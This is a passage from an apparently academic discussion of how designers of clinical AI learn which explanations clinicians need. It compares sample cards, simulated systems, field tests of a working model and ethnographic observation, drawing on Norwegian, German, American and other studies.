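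Clinicians can also learn what kinds of explanation exist by seeing samples, such as a bar chart of contributions next to a list of similar patients, without attending a course. Samples take little work to make, because a drawing or a screen with invented numbers is enough. Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *EUCA*, argue that teams should let users criticise rough versions first, because teams find it hard to drop an early design once they have put work into it.

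### Twelve forms of explanation

EUCA (End-User-Centered Explainable AI) is a kit for this purpose from Simon Fraser University in Canada. Jin and colleagues went through the technical literature, noted the form in which each method presents its explanation, and kept the forms that people can read without technical knowledge. Eight of the 12 forms explain a model or a prediction. The other four show the input, the output, the training data and the model's performance as background.

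The researchers drew the forms on cards, with invented content, for four decisions: pricing a house, checking diabetes risk, buying a self-driving car and studying for an exam on birds. In 2019 they tried the cards with 32 lay people around Vancouver. The table shows the eight explanatory forms adapted to the readmission model, along with the main reactions.

| Form | Card for the readmission model | Reactions of the lay participants |
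|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Earlier admissions +0.08, age +0.06, sodium −0.01 | Everyone understood it, but some read it as cause and effect |
| Feature shape | A line showing how the score rises with age | They liked the graph, but a few noted that it ignores other inputs |
| Feature interaction | A heat map of the score for each combination of age and earlier admissions | Only a few could read it |
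| Similar example | Past patients with nearly the same data | Intuitive, but confusing when the examples had different predictions |
| Typical example | A typical high-risk patient | Most took it for another similar example |
| Counterfactual example | The same patient with one admission fewer, now below the threshold | Good for seeing what to change, but some confused it with feature attribution |
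| Decision rule | "If over 75 and admitted twice before, then high risk" | Some thought that people had given the AI these instructions |
| Decision tree | The same kind of rule as a branching diagram | Logical, but sometimes too much to take in |

Seeing how people misread sample explanations is at least as useful as learning which ones they prefer. Participants chose feature attribution most often, on 143 of 248 occasions. But one person, seeing that body weight had counted for more than exercise in the diabetes prediction, decided to change their diet instead of going to the gym. The chart did not justify that decision. A hospital team would want to know about such a mistake before choosing the chart.

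Each form of explanation comes from existing algorithms, so a clinician who picks a card is unlikely to ask for one that nobody can build. But the model must still use the right data, as with the ward doctor's weight chart.

### How a card session runs

Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2024), in *The AI-DEC*, present a deck that also covers how and when an explanation reaches the user. They took its four parts from a theory of how companies communicate with their distributors:

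- Content is what the explanation tells the user, such as performance figures, causes or examples.
- Modality is the form it takes, such as a list, a diagram, a metaphor or everyday language.
- Frequency is when it appears: at a set moment, in stages or on request.
- Direction is whether the user only receives it, can respond to it, or shares the exchange with colleagues.

Each part also has a blank card with the heading "Design Your Own!". The researchers tried the deck in one-hour sessions with 16 people who already used AI at work, six of them physicians. The session with one radiologist, who used software that detects abnormalities in medical images, shows how this works:

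1. The radiologist read a list of questions that people ask about AI systems and chose the five kinds that mattered most at work.
2. To meet these needs, the radiologist combined cards from the four parts into an explanation.
3. On a blank card, the radiologist asked for a list of possible outcomes ranked by probability.
4. The radiologist described the design and how it would fit into the working day.
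5. The researcher asked how useful the cards had been.

The radiologist designed two ways of explaining the software's reasons. Experienced colleagues would get a list of alternative possibilities with figures and rankings, but only on request. Trainees would get causes and examples in words and diagrams after every output, and could ask further questions. The template by Köhl and colleagues treats these as two requirements because they concern two groups. It has no slot for modality or direction, so a team that uses only the template could easily forget to ask about them.

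The list in step 1 was the Question Bank by Liao and colleagues (2020), which sorts people's needs for explanation into categories with typical questions. A team can also use such a list without cards. For example, a ward doctor might mark "Why did this patient get 0.23?" and "How sure is the model?" but skip a question about training data. The team would then look for methods that answer the marked questions. Jin and colleagues object that the team chooses methods directly from the questions. Users do not see the result until the team has designed or built it, and Liao and colleagues gave no evidence that the recommended methods answer the questions.

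Four of the 16 participants, including two physicians, thought the AI-DEC cards would be hard to use for an unfamiliar system. All 16 had used their own system for at least three months, whereas the Norwegian clinicians had never used a system like the one in their study. Three participants suggested first giving people a short summary of what the system can do, which would bring back a little of the teaching that samples were supposed to replace.

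Jin and colleagues ran their sessions in two rounds. They first showed a situation as a storyboard, such as a healthy person whom the software rates as likely to get diabetes, and asked what that person would want explained. In the second round they brought out the cards. Participants could rank, combine or alter these, or draw their own. This order lets people answer in their own words before the samples influence them. Obaidi and colleagues recommend the same order for checklists.

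### A person who plays the model

Researchers can also simulate a whole system, a technique called Wizard of Oz. A clinician works through past or invented cases on a screen that appears to run a prediction model. A hidden researcher chooses which score and explanation appear next, usually by following a script, and can type a reply if the clinician asks something unexpected.

The clinician therefore reacts to a working system before anyone has trained a model, and the researcher can deliberately make the system wrong about a particular patient. However, the hidden person may answer questions that no model could. A clinician who asks why the score rose overnight might get a sensible medical reason, leading the team to record a requirement it cannot meet. So the script should contain only answers that the planned model could produce. Lee and colleagues list the technique among the established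 methods for designing AI around its users, but none of the clinician studies described below used it.

### Comparisons of explanation types in 2026

*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* surveyed 39 nurses and physicians at two American university health systems about a neural network that estimates whether a patient on an ordinary ward will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. The survey took about 48 minutes. For each of five patients, based on altered real records, participants ranked the five measurements that best showed the patient was in danger. They then saw three kinds of explanation in random order (a feature attribution, a counterfactual and a rule) and could change their ranking after each.

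The first three rows of the table give average agreement on a scale from −2 to +2.

| | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| It increased my trust in the prediction | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It increased my understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Changes to the ranking after seeing it | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attribution came first in every row, but its lead in the ratings was only about 0.2 on a scale four points wide. When participants rated the three types again at the end, the differences in trust and understanding could have been due to chance. The attribution charts also showed more measurements, 5.6 on average, because the researchers added any that appeared in the other two explanations. On average, the counterfactuals changed 3.8 measurements and the rules had 3.8 conditions. A longer list gives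 people more measurements to move into their ranking, which may explain part of attribution's lead in the last row.

For *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, researchers interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany, and showed them a prototype that would warn a cardiologist when a patient at home was about to get suddenly worse. Everyone saw three explanations for the same patient: a SHAP bar chart of seven blood values, a table of three counterfactuals, and a rule that used two blood values. Twelve of the 15 ranked the SHAP chart first. Ten ranked the rule last, although two ranked it first.

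Participants' criticisms of the samples are more useful to a designer than their rankings. Six people misread the three counterfactuals as one patient's values over time. A cardiologist warned that the suggested rise in haemoglobin might prompt someone to give a transfusion, which would be the wrong treatment. Others found the rule too obvious to be useful. Participants also asked for information that none of the samples included, such as normal ranges and the change in a value since an earlier test. One cardiologist said, "The delta from the starting value tells me who is at risk."

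The preference for SHAP is harder to interpret. Participants may have liked the chart because it confirmed what they already thought. Ten remarked that it agreed with their clinical judgement, and two senior cardiologists had checked beforehand that the patient and the explanations were plausible. Each method also had its own layout, so participants may have preferred a bar chart to a table of numbers or a line of text, regardless of the method.

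### A ventilation screen for physicians and nurses

*An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* (Jung, Zerlik and colleagues, also 2026) tested a mock-up for a system that will recommend ventilator settings in intensive care. In an earlier questionnaire, future users had looked at simple drawings of 17 kinds of explanation and chosen five. The mock-up showed two of these next to the recommendation, namely how certain the system is and a warning when an input value is unusual. A second screen showed which inputs were available, how important each was, and simplified rules approximating how the system reached its recommendation.

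Four resident physicians and four intensive-care nurses from one German hospital discussed the mock-up in separate groups, partly so that the physicians would not influence the nurses. Both groups liked the first screen. The physicians chose the most detailed of three versions of the list of available inputs, and the nurses chose the shortest. Both groups understood the chart of important inputs, but the nurses doubted they would use it, and one physician wrote that it was unclear what consequences to draw from it. The physicians thought a version showing how importance had changed over time, an idea from an earlier Zurich prototype, was better suited to research than to daily work.

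Future users had picked the rules in the questionnaire, but all four physicians rejected them as unsuitable for clinical practice. Three found the rules clear and attractive, but all four thought users might believe they understood the system when they had seen only a rough approximation. Clinicians can thus choose an explanation from a drawing and then reject it after looking at it for longer.

Because of this objection, the researchers never showed the rules to the nurses, so the physicians influenced what the nurses could comment on after all. The nurses may also have wanted less detail because they were new to the project and had little or no experience of AI systems, rather than because of their profession. All four physicians had worked on the project before and probably knew something about AI.

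### Earlier prototypes

In *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations*, a Pittsburgh study, Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser (2020) showed 21 staff from a children's intensive care unit five ways of displaying SHAP values from a model that predicts death in hospital. Nurses tended to want simple, fixed displays with information they could act on, while physicians preferred displays they could explore.

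Staff also objected to predictions that made no clinical sense. For example, a low score on a coma scale could raise the predicted risk even though the patient was only sedated. They therefore wanted to see the patient's treatments alongside the explanation. They also wanted the average risk shown more prominently, since a risk of 40% is more worrying when the average is 2%. Barda and colleagues drew a revised display but did not test it in that study.

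Shulha, Hovdebo and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Explainable Machine Learning in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, involved physicians in Montreal from the start. Seven physicians in focus groups discussed three possible tools for COVID-19 and favoured one that estimates the severity of the disease from chest X-rays. Two of them then criticised a static screen, and five tried a working version.

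On the static screen, the developers had put the X-ray and its heat map first. The two physicians said that this reversed the order in which they assess a patient, so the developers moved the patient's history and test results to the front. They also let users turn the heat map off to look at the X-ray itself. With the working version, physicians assumed that the laboratory values and vital signs on the screen contributed to the score, although pop-up texts explained that the model used only the X-ray. The developers had included these data because physicians need them to judge the patient, but their presence made the prediction look better informed than it was.

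### Needs that no sample covers

Critics of this approach point out that clinicians can only choose from explanations that developers have thought of. Both comparisons from 2026 offered feature attribution, counterfactuals and rules, so they could not show whether clinicians would have preferred something else. The Norwegian timeline of risk is not among EUCA's 12 forms, unless we count it as a more detailed output. A team that showed clinicians every EUCA card might therefore have missed the explanation that satisfied Hanne.

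Defenders can reply that participants are free to draw their own cards and criticise the ones they get. The radiologist's ranked list and the cardiologists' request for changes over time both went beyond the samples. This only partly answers the objection, because most such requests add to a display that participants have just seen.

### Samples that are never wrong

Clinicians can't test a sample explanation the way someone trying on lenses can check whether the letters are sharp, because there is usually no real patient and the prediction is rarely wrong. In the American survey, the researchers took all five cases from the 5% of patients with the highest predicted risk and altered the data to raise the risk further. An expert confirmed that the patients seemed to be in danger, so no participant saw a false alarm. Jung and colleagues used no patient cases, and acknowledge that this gave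 participants little reason to want an explanation. The mock-ups in Norway, where the first useful question came only after the model had contradicted the clinicians, may have failed partly for the same reason.

Teams can write disagreement into a sample, as Jin and colleagues did in their storyboards, or have the hidden person in a simulated system give a wrong score. They can also use real predictions, some of which will look odd, as the coma score did in Pittsburgh. But suitable cases can be hard to find. Shulha and colleagues, for example, struggled to find X-rays for which the explanation clearly showed why the model had gone wrong. Invented cases also have clinicians defend a scripted opinion, whereas Hanne defended her own opinion about an infant she had just examined.

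### Preference and use

Clinicians who choose an explanation in an interview may not use it on a ward. In the American survey, 18 of the 39 participants wanted to see several types of explanation together, as did eight of the 15 in Germany. The why-not mentality may account for some of these requests. However, 30 of the 39 American participants preferred a short list of the most important inputs to a complete one. Jung and colleagues also caution that clinicians' opinions of explanation displays in intensive care may not match how they use them or how the displays affect decisions.

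Defenders of samples mostly claim less than this objection assumes. They use samples to discard bad designs early. If clinicians misread a table or a rule misleads them, that is a good reason to change the design, whether or not they would have used it. Starting with real use is also difficult. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* points out that testing in live practice generally requires a certified medical device, and certification requires developers to show that the system is transparent. The Norwegian team avoided this problem by having clinicians decide before they saw the score, but it already had a trained model. A team that is still deciding what kind of model to build can show clinicians only samples or a simulation.

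## The view that needs appear only when a working model is used in the clinic

Clinicians shown a sample explanation usually judge an invented patient, and the prediction is rarely wrong. Some researchers therefore hold that a team can learn what to explain only by letting clinicians use a working model on their own patients and watching how they react. Sporsem and colleagues drew this conclusion from the Norwegian case. They also point out that the German comparison of interviews, focus groups and surveys excluded observation, so it did not test whether observation would have worked better.

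A team that starts this way has no stated need to go by, so it has to guess what to show clinicians first. Hypothesis-driven requirement formation turns the guessing into a procedure. Developers guess which explanation clinicians need, build it, watch how they react, and keep, change or drop the guess. (Miller also calls Evaluative AI "hypothesis-driven", but there the hypotheses are a clinician's ideas about a patient.)

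### Writing down a guess and testing it

The procedure comes from companies that build software for large numbers of customers. Melegati, Wang and Abrahamsson (2019), in *Hypotheses engineering*, contrast it with ordinary development, in which a team finds out what users want, writes it down as requirements and builds it. In experiment-driven development, the team instead writes down a hypothesis that an experiment may refute, and it writes code mainly to learn about its users.

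Melegati and colleagues describe two detailed versions. In HYPEX, which Helena Holmström Olsson and Jan Bosch developed from case studies of three companies, a team picks its most promising feature, writes down what it expects users to do with it, and builds only the smallest useful part. It then compares what users did with what it expected. If the two differ, the team lists possible reasons, and if the most likely one is that the feature does not meet a need, it builds an alternative. The second version, the RIGHT model, is similar. Both draw on the Build-Measure-Learn cycle from Eric Ries's Lean Startup, a method for new companies. The team runs such a test with a minimum viable product, which Ries defines as the version that yields the most knowledge about customers for the least effort.

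An invented example for the readmission model shows how this could work in a hospital:

1. The team writes down its guess. Ward doctors on the discharge round will want to know which inputs raised a patient's score, because they will check those inputs in the record before sending the patient home.
2. It builds the least that can test the guess. One line of text under the score, naming the two inputs that raised it most, is enough.
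3. It decides beforehand which reaction would count against the guess. The developers might agree to drop it if doctors check a named input for fewer than five of the next 30 patients with a high score.
4. It observes. Someone joins the round and notes what the doctors look at, what they ask and what they do next.
5. It keeps, changes or drops the guess. If the doctors ignore the line but ask what the score was yesterday, the next guess will concern change over time.

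Developers will be most tempted to skip step 3. *How to Implement Hypothesis-Driven Development*, a guide from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, offers a template in which a team states what it believes a new capability will achieve and which measurable signal will show that it has succeeded. The team has to name the signal before the test, because people who already know the result tend to interpret it in their own favour. *Design hypothesis*, from 18F, a former design office of the US government, recommends almost the same wording. Both templates include only a sign of success. Developers who have spent weeks on a chart can find such a sign in almost any polite remark, so naming a sign of failure is at least as useful.

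In practice, teams are less orderly than they are in these models. In *From MVPs to pivots*, Khanna, Nguyen-Duc and Wang (2018) reconstructed the history of two software startups they were involved in. One startup formed seven hypotheses and built seven minimum viable products. But no product tested the first hypothesis, that founders lack time and need software tools, and two products tested none of the hypotheses.

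Hospitals also have far fewer users than the companies that developed the method. Thoughtworks gives the example of a travel website that enlarges its hotel pictures and looks for a 5% rise in customers who view them and then book within 48 hours. The Norwegian clinic takes about 30 infants a year into its screening programme, so its evidence will consist mostly of single remarks and actions. New versions also take longer to reach users, because a hospital cannot release a medical device continuously. *The Viability of Continuous Experimentation in Early-Stage Software Startups* (2022) cites research that treats experimentation as the last step for a company, after it has learned to release software continuously.

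### The Norwegian team's guesses

The Norwegian team followed a rough version of the procedure. Its interviews with clinicians were of some use, because the developers learned enough about the clinic to make several guesses about which explanations might be valuable. Three of these guesses are clear from the case.

| Guess | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A score without any explanation will provoke questions | The first version showed only the score | No question about the first infant, one from Hanne about the second |
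| Clinicians will want technical detail about how the model works | The developers waited for someone to ask | The clinicians did not demand it |
| A timeline of risk will let clinicians judge the prediction | The next version added the graph | The clinicians used it from the third infant on, including when they disagreed with the model |

The first guess was right, but if the team had agreed to drop it when the clinicians asked nothing about the first infant, they would have stopped just before Hanne's question. A rule for dropping a guess therefore has to specify how many cases to try first.

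The developers recognised only later that their second guess was an assumption. Several explained that they had made it because they felt personally responsible for whether the predictions were correct, and some were parents themselves. Writing the assumption down at the start might have shown them that it was only a guess. The evidence against the assumption is rather weak, because people seldom ask for something they do not know exists. A better test would have put a heat map next to the graph for a few infants and recorded which display the clinicians used.

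Infant eight, whose risk the model put at 76%, was the hardest test of the third guess. Hanne's reaction to the graph was, "My first thought is: what did I miss?" Hanne watched the video again and did another assessment of the infant's movement quality, on which the infant did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but they wanted to watch the child more closely. Sporsem and colleagues count this as a success for the graph because it led the clinicians to use their expertise. But the 76% score without the graph might also have sent Hanne back to the video. Most of the five-second windows in this infant's graph were above the cut-off, so the graph could hardly have directed anyone to a particular moment.

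### How long a team may wait for a disagreement

Hanne's first useful question and the hardest test of the graph both came from a disagreement. When a clinician disagrees with a model, the clinician may have overlooked something, the model may be wrong, or the model may be predicting something different from what the clinician is judging. The clinician has to find out which, and whatever they check to do so, such as the video or an earlier test result, is a good candidate for the explanation the system should offer.

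Disagreements may be rare, however. Suppose, for illustration, that a model and the clinicians disagree about one patient in ten, and that each patient is independent of the others. The chance of no disagreement among nine patients is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. For a 95% chance of at least one disagreement, the team needs 29 patients, about a year's intake at the Norwegian clinic, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05.

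One clash may not be enough, because the first raises the question and the team needs another to test its answer. The same assumptions give the following figures for different rates of disagreement:

| Rate of clashes (invented) | Chance that nine patients bring none | Patients for a 95% chance of one clash | Patients for a 95% chance of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 63% | 59 | 93 |
| 1 in 10 | 39% | 29 | 46 |
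| 1 in 5 | 13% | 14 | 22 |

If the rate was one in ten, the Norwegian team was lucky to see two clashes, because nine infants would produce two or more only about 23% of the time. The rate may well have been higher, but two clashes in nine cases are compatible with any rate from about 3% to 60%.

The waiting time also depends on what a team counts as a clash. In the preliminary account, the physiotherapist agreed with the model's prediction that the risk was low, but was troubled that it seemed so certain when the clinicians were slightly worried. If only opposite conclusions count, infant eight was the only clash. Differences in confidence are probably more common than opposite conclusions, and a team can find them by asking clinicians, before they see the score, to write down their own estimate and how sure they are of it.

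A team can also shorten the wait by running the model on old videos of patients, picking out those where its result differs from the original clinicians' assessment, and having other clinicians work through these cases. It must leave out videos used to train the model, since the model will do unusually well on those. The infants' later diagnoses would be known, so the team could tell whether the model or the original clinicians had been right. But the new clinicians would be judging infants they had never examined, which studying a working model in the clinic was partly meant to avoid.

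### Diana Forsythe and the migraine project

Observation has a longer history in medical AI. The anthropologist Diana Forsythe, who died in 1997, studied the people who built expert systems, which were rule-based programs such as MYCIN. In her essay collection *Studying Those Who Study Us*, she asks what these designers assume about their users and about knowledge in general.

The designers usually obtained their rules by interviewing an expert about how they solved problems and turning the answers into code. After long fieldwork among the designers, Forsythe (1993) argued in *The Construction of Work in Artificial Intelligence* that this procedure was selective. The designers also left out parts of their own work when they described it. Their systems tended to fail abruptly on problems just outside the area the rules covered, which the designers called falling off the "knowledge cliff".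 They considered this a purely technical problem, but Forsythe argued that it also came from their own unspoken assumptions.

Forsythe later worked on a program for people with migraine, built at the University of Pittsburgh and described in *An intelligent interactive system for delivering individualized information to patients* (Buchanan, Moore and colleagues, 1995). The program asked patients about their headaches before they saw the doctor, and afterwards explained the diagnosis and treatment to them in everyday language. To begin the project, fieldworkers spent 70 hours watching consultations at seven neurology sites, with 78 patients, 29 of whom had headaches. They also interviewed 12 people with migraine outside the clinic, for a little over an hour each.

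The designers had assumed, and neurologists had confirmed, that patients would know little about their condition and would want textbook information about what happens in the body during a migraine and about the effects and side effects of the drugs. The designers therefore planned a conventional teaching program.

The fieldwork contradicted both assumptions. Patients knew a great deal about their own migraines, though not the kind of thing doctors learn from textbooks. They most wanted to know whether they had something serious, such as a stroke or a brain tumour. Next they wanted to know how the headaches fitted in with what they knew about their bodies and lives, and what they would have to do about them. What a migraine is and how the drugs work were near the bottom of their priorities. Patients often did not mention their fear to the doctor, so the designers had the program address it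 for everyone. The designers also listed 166 information needs that patients had expressed.

The neurologists wrongly expected patients to be curious about the mechanism they themselves had studied, much as the Norwegian developers did with clinicians. But the neurologists were answering on behalf of the patients, so the project is not evidence against asking people directly. Buchanan and colleagues added the interviews because patients might keep some needs from their doctors, and the interviews brought up matters that seldom arose in consultations. The program also made no predictions, and the fieldworkers identified the patients' needs without a finished version of it. The project therefore supports careful fieldwork, but not the stronger claim that users need a working system before their needs appear.

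### Ethnography in requirements work

Ethnography is the anthropologist's method of spending long periods with people in their own surroundings, watching what they do and asking about it. System designers became interested because people often describe their work differently from how they do it. In *Presenting Ethnography in the Requirements Process*, Hughes, O'Brien and colleagues (1995) listed studies of photocopier use, air traffic control, police work and underground railway control rooms, but admitted that ethnographers had been better at criticising other methods than at proving the value of their own in commercial software projects.

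This method suits hospitals because much of the work there depends on people adjusting to one another. *Studying technology use as social practice* (2011) describes how staff build up a patient's care through many small contributions, each responding to what colleagues have just done. Gaps and inconsistencies between their records leave them room to adapt. The article mentions a computerised system for ordering drugs and tests that was not designed to allow for this adaptation. Its introduction was associated with higher mortality, but this does not prove that the design caused the deaths, or that observers would have noticed the problem in time.

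The Norwegian team consisted mainly of data scientists with little experience of qualitative research, and several were surprised that watching clinicians helped more than asking them. But nobody needed a prediction model to see the clinicians replay video clips, the habit that suggested the graph. A developer who had spent a week in the clinic before the project began might have noticed it too. The working model contributed separately, by producing a score that Hanne wanted to check.

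Observations are also harder to interpret when the system keeps changing. *Redefining intelligence*, based on fieldwork in two Dutch and two Estonian hospitals, describes clinicians and algorithms continuously adjusting to each other until it is difficult to tell what each contributed to a decision. A team that updates its model and its explanation at the same time will not know which update changed the clinicians' reaction.

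### Cost, permission and trust

A field test takes a lot of people and time. The Norwegian team had five members, two of them specialists in XAI, and two of the model's developers advised it. Together with three clinicians, they needed well over a year to cover nine infants. Sporsem and Finserås did much of the observing and gave the developers summaries, which an ordinary project would have to pay someone to do. A laboratory test would also have taken a lot of work, because the developers would have had to build every candidate explanation beforehand. In the clinic, they built only what seemed needed after the previous infant's case.

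Permission to test a working model in the clinic may be harder to get than funding. Technology used in European hospitals must comply with the Medical Device Regulation. The Norwegian project had research funding, so it could treat its tests as research, and after long ethical discussions the head of the clinic allowed the team to include ten infants. A company selling software may not have this option. Clinicians had to decide on treatment before seeing the score, but this was not a complete safeguard, because they wanted to watch infant eight more closely after seeing it. If the model was wrong, the family may have had extra appointments and worry.

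People may behave differently when watched (the Hawthorne effect). Sporsem wore hospital scrubs and spent whole days in the clinic so that the staff would get used to Sporsem's presence. But in the scene that opens the preliminary account, Sporsem shows the physiotherapist the score on a laptop, and it would be impolite to ignore it. The team's product owner, who set its priorities, was a clinician who had collected the training videos and ran the startup that hoped to sell the application. Colleagues may not have wanted to disappoint either of them. A team can check for this by recording how often clinicians open an explanation when no observer is present.

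Early versions can also put users off because they are rough by design, and a clinic with three users has nobody to replace them if they lose confidence in the model. The Norwegian clinicians only shrugged at the first score, but if the model had begun with an obvious mistake, they might have stopped taking part before the team could learn from their objections. Managers who expect the system to save time can also be disappointed, so Sporsem and colleagues advise developers to warn them early that checking predictions will slow the work down.

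### Whether the model has to be real

A team that trains its model first may find out too late that clinicians needed a glass-box model. Sporsem and colleagues leave open whether a minimum viable product must contain a fully trained model. It doesn't have to in Ries's sense, since the startups that Khanna and colleagues studied counted mock-ups, explanatory videos and services performed by hand as minimum viable products.

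The real model revealed a need that the Norwegian mock-ups had not. But the field test differed from the mock-up sessions in several ways at once. It used a real model, the clinicians had just examined a real infant, and the second infant's score did not fit their impression. The case does not show which of these differences mattered most. Interviewees in Toronto expressed a wish much like Hanne's in response to only an invented disagreement, so a mock-up that contradicted the Norwegian clinicians might have prompted the question months earlier.

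A real model still has two advantages over a mock-up or a hidden person playing the model. It makes its own mistakes, including some that no developer would think to script, and it limits the team to explanations it can supply. For models that use tables of patient data, one compromise is to quickly fit a simple weighted score to a hospital's past records and have clinicians react to it while the team decides what to build. The score's mistakes will differ from the final model's, so the team would have to repeat at least part of the test.

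### Preparing a system before the clinical test

Teams can reduce the risks of a field test by doing more beforehand. Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher (2025), in *Before the Clinic*, propose a set of things to build and check before clinical evaluation, based on needs that earlier studies have already documented, above all the Toronto interviews. They still want clinicians to join the project from the start. They divide the preparation into two parts:

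- Transparent design covers explanations of single predictions and a description of the whole system, including how it combines different sources of data and which patients' records its developers used.
- Operable design covers reliability. The team checks whether predicted risks match how often the event occurs, whether the system recognises cases about which it is uncertain, and how it performs with missing data, in different groups of patients and at other hospitals.

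The proposal also includes tests of the explanations. One is to alter the inputs marked as important and see whether the prediction changes, as the Norwegian project's researchers did with their heat maps. Another is to check whether two nearly identical patients receive similar explanations. Clinicians on a ward cannot run these tests, so a field test does not replace them.

Such preparation would have helped the Norwegian team in some respects. One type of explanation on the list picks out the stretches of time that mattered most for a prediction, much as the graph does, so the developers would have had a similar idea before the first infant arrived. Checking predicted risks against outcomes would also have helped show how seriously to take a score of 76%, though only roughly, because there were few test infants. Bakumenko and colleagues note that badly calibrated models undermine trust,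 so the check would also have made a disappointing start less likely.

But the list also includes feature attribution, which the project's researchers had already worked on for years and the clinicians never requested. Bakumenko and colleagues do not rank the items and leave guidance on priorities to future work. They have not yet tested whether systems prepared in this way do better in the clinic, and they accept that only studies with users can show whether an explanation is usable and useful. They also warn against delaying contact with clinicians to perfect the explanations.

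A more complete first version can also make needs harder to discover. The Norwegian developers deliberately left out all explanation at first, so that the clinicians would have to say what was missing. If the first screen had shown a heat map, a list of important body points and a confidence score, Hanne might have commented on those instead of asking to see the part of the video that the model had used. A team could avoid this by doing all the reliability checks in advance, preparing a few explanations from the documented needs, and showing one only when a clinician asks a question it could answer.

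## Why the clinicians could not answer

Whether a team should interview clinicians before it has a working model depends on why the Norwegian clinicians had no answer. The case suggests this argument:

1. Clinicians can name an explanation they need only if they can picture the system that would give it.
2. The Norwegian clinicians could not picture such a system.
3. So asking them what the system should explain could not produce requirements.

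The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The evidence for the second premise comes mainly from the developers, but the premise is believable because the term "AI system" was new to many of the people in the study. The first premise is more doubtful. The migraine patients in Pittsburgh expressed many needs for information without picturing a program, because the fieldworkers asked them about migraine. "Picture" is also ambiguous. It could mean knowing how a neural network turns a video into a score, but even the developers knew this only in part, and Hanne still asked a useful question. It could also mean imagining the moment when a score contradicts one's own judgement, which requires no knowledge of networks.

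The argument also leaves open why the clinicians could not picture the system. There are at least four possible causes, which call for different remedies:

| Possible cause | What should help | What should help little |
|---|---|---|
| They knew too little about machine learning | Teaching them before the interview | Asking about a real patient without teaching them |
| Their expertise is tacit, so they cannot put it fully into words | Watching them work | Teaching them about machine learning |
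| They had to imagine the situation, with little time to do so | A real case with a real prediction | Teaching them about machine learning |
| The question was mistaken: they had no need to see inside the model, and the developers assumed one | Asking what they do when they are unsure about an infant | Describing the model better |

### Too little knowledge of machine learning

The Toronto clinicians answered interviewers readily. They knew machine-learning tools, but they also had a disagreement with the model to think about, so it is unclear which of these helped them answer.

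Hanne's case is evidence that lack of knowledge was not the whole cause. The clinicians had no training between the first infant and the second, but once the model contradicted them, Hanne had a precise question. The first infant's score could already have taught them how the system behaves, but the mock-ups should have taught them much the same thing and revealed no usable needs.

### Skills that experts cannot describe

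The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi developed the idea of tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts from skills such as cycling. Cyclists keep their balance through many small movements that most of them could not describe. They rely on these movements while attending to riding. If they focus on the movements instead, they ride worse, just as a batsman who looks at the bat instead of the ball misses the stroke.

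Polanyi thought diagnosis works the same way. Medical students learn lists of symptoms from textbooks, but the lists are useless until they learn to apply them at the bedside. Experienced doctors recognise a disease much as we recognise a face, without being able to say which features they go by. A clinician in the Norwegian study described assessing infants in similar terms: "you get this gut feeling, this suspicion, from observing the child."

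This helps explain why a replayed clip, which shows the whole movement, suited the clinicians. Polanyi gives the example of the spy Klaus Fuchs, who hesitated to identify a suspected accomplice from photographs and recognised him only after seeing a film of the man walking.

Tacit skill is a less convincing explanation of why the interviews failed. People who cannot say how they recognise a risk may still be able to say what they would like to look at, as Hanne did in one sentence. Polanyi also did not think tacit knowledge was always impossible to convey. For example, British police had a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features, from which witnesses could assemble a face they probably could not have described. By analogy, clinicians should have been able to pick out useful parts of a mock-up, but they did not. Preston (2022) argues that Polanyi's theory works better for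 some of the problems he applied it to than for others, so we should not assume that an unstated need for an explanation is like a cyclist's sense of balance.

### Ship surveyors with an ordinary program

Experts leave out important things even when the software doesn't involve AI. In *Knowns and Unknowns*, Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues (2023) studied DNV, a company whose surveyors inspect ships and issue the certificates ships need to sail in international waters. DNV was replacing the 2004 program that about 1,000 surveyors used to plan and record inspections. The developers had held a three-day workshop with 50 surveyors and tested new versions with them every two or three months.

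The researchers interviewed nine people and spent more than 80 hours following seven surveyors, including through narrow storage tanks. They saw one surveyor decide within minutes of boarding to check the lights certified for explosive surroundings, and then find many other faults. The surveyor attributed this to a "gut feeling" that was impossible to describe to developers. Others relied on clues such as fresh paint, an untidy deck or a stressed crew.

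The surveyors also left out ordinary facts about their work. They often had to wait, for instance while the crew measured gas in a tank, and they recorded faults during these short, unpredictable breaks. Entering a fault in the program required so many taps that they took photographs or wrote notes by hand instead. They also did not mention having coffee with the captain, because they thought it was irrelevant to developers, although a friendly captain could get them into more parts of the ship. DNV had added a chat function to capture the advice surveyors gave one another, but they still phoned each other about anything complicated.

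Lack of knowledge about machine learning cannot explain these omissions, because the program did not use it and DNV's surveyors had worked with the program's predecessor for years. Unlike the Norwegian clinicians, the surveyors did not fall silent. They said enough in the workshop for a designer to write descriptions of what they needed, but they left out whatever they took for granted. Much of what they left out was not tacit in Polanyi's sense, since a surveyor can easily say that breaks are short once someone knows to ask.

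The study therefore supports watching experts at work, but it is not independent of the Norwegian case, because Tor Sporsem led both. The researchers went aboard instead of the developers, and the study did not test whether the program improved after the visits.

### How well people know their own reasons

Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues compared what surveyors said with what they did, and found that the surveyors simplified their work in interviews. Psychologists have studied such differences for decades. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. When people give reasons, they rely on theories about what would plausibly have influenced them, and these theories are sometimes correct.

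In their best-known experiment, 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when asked.

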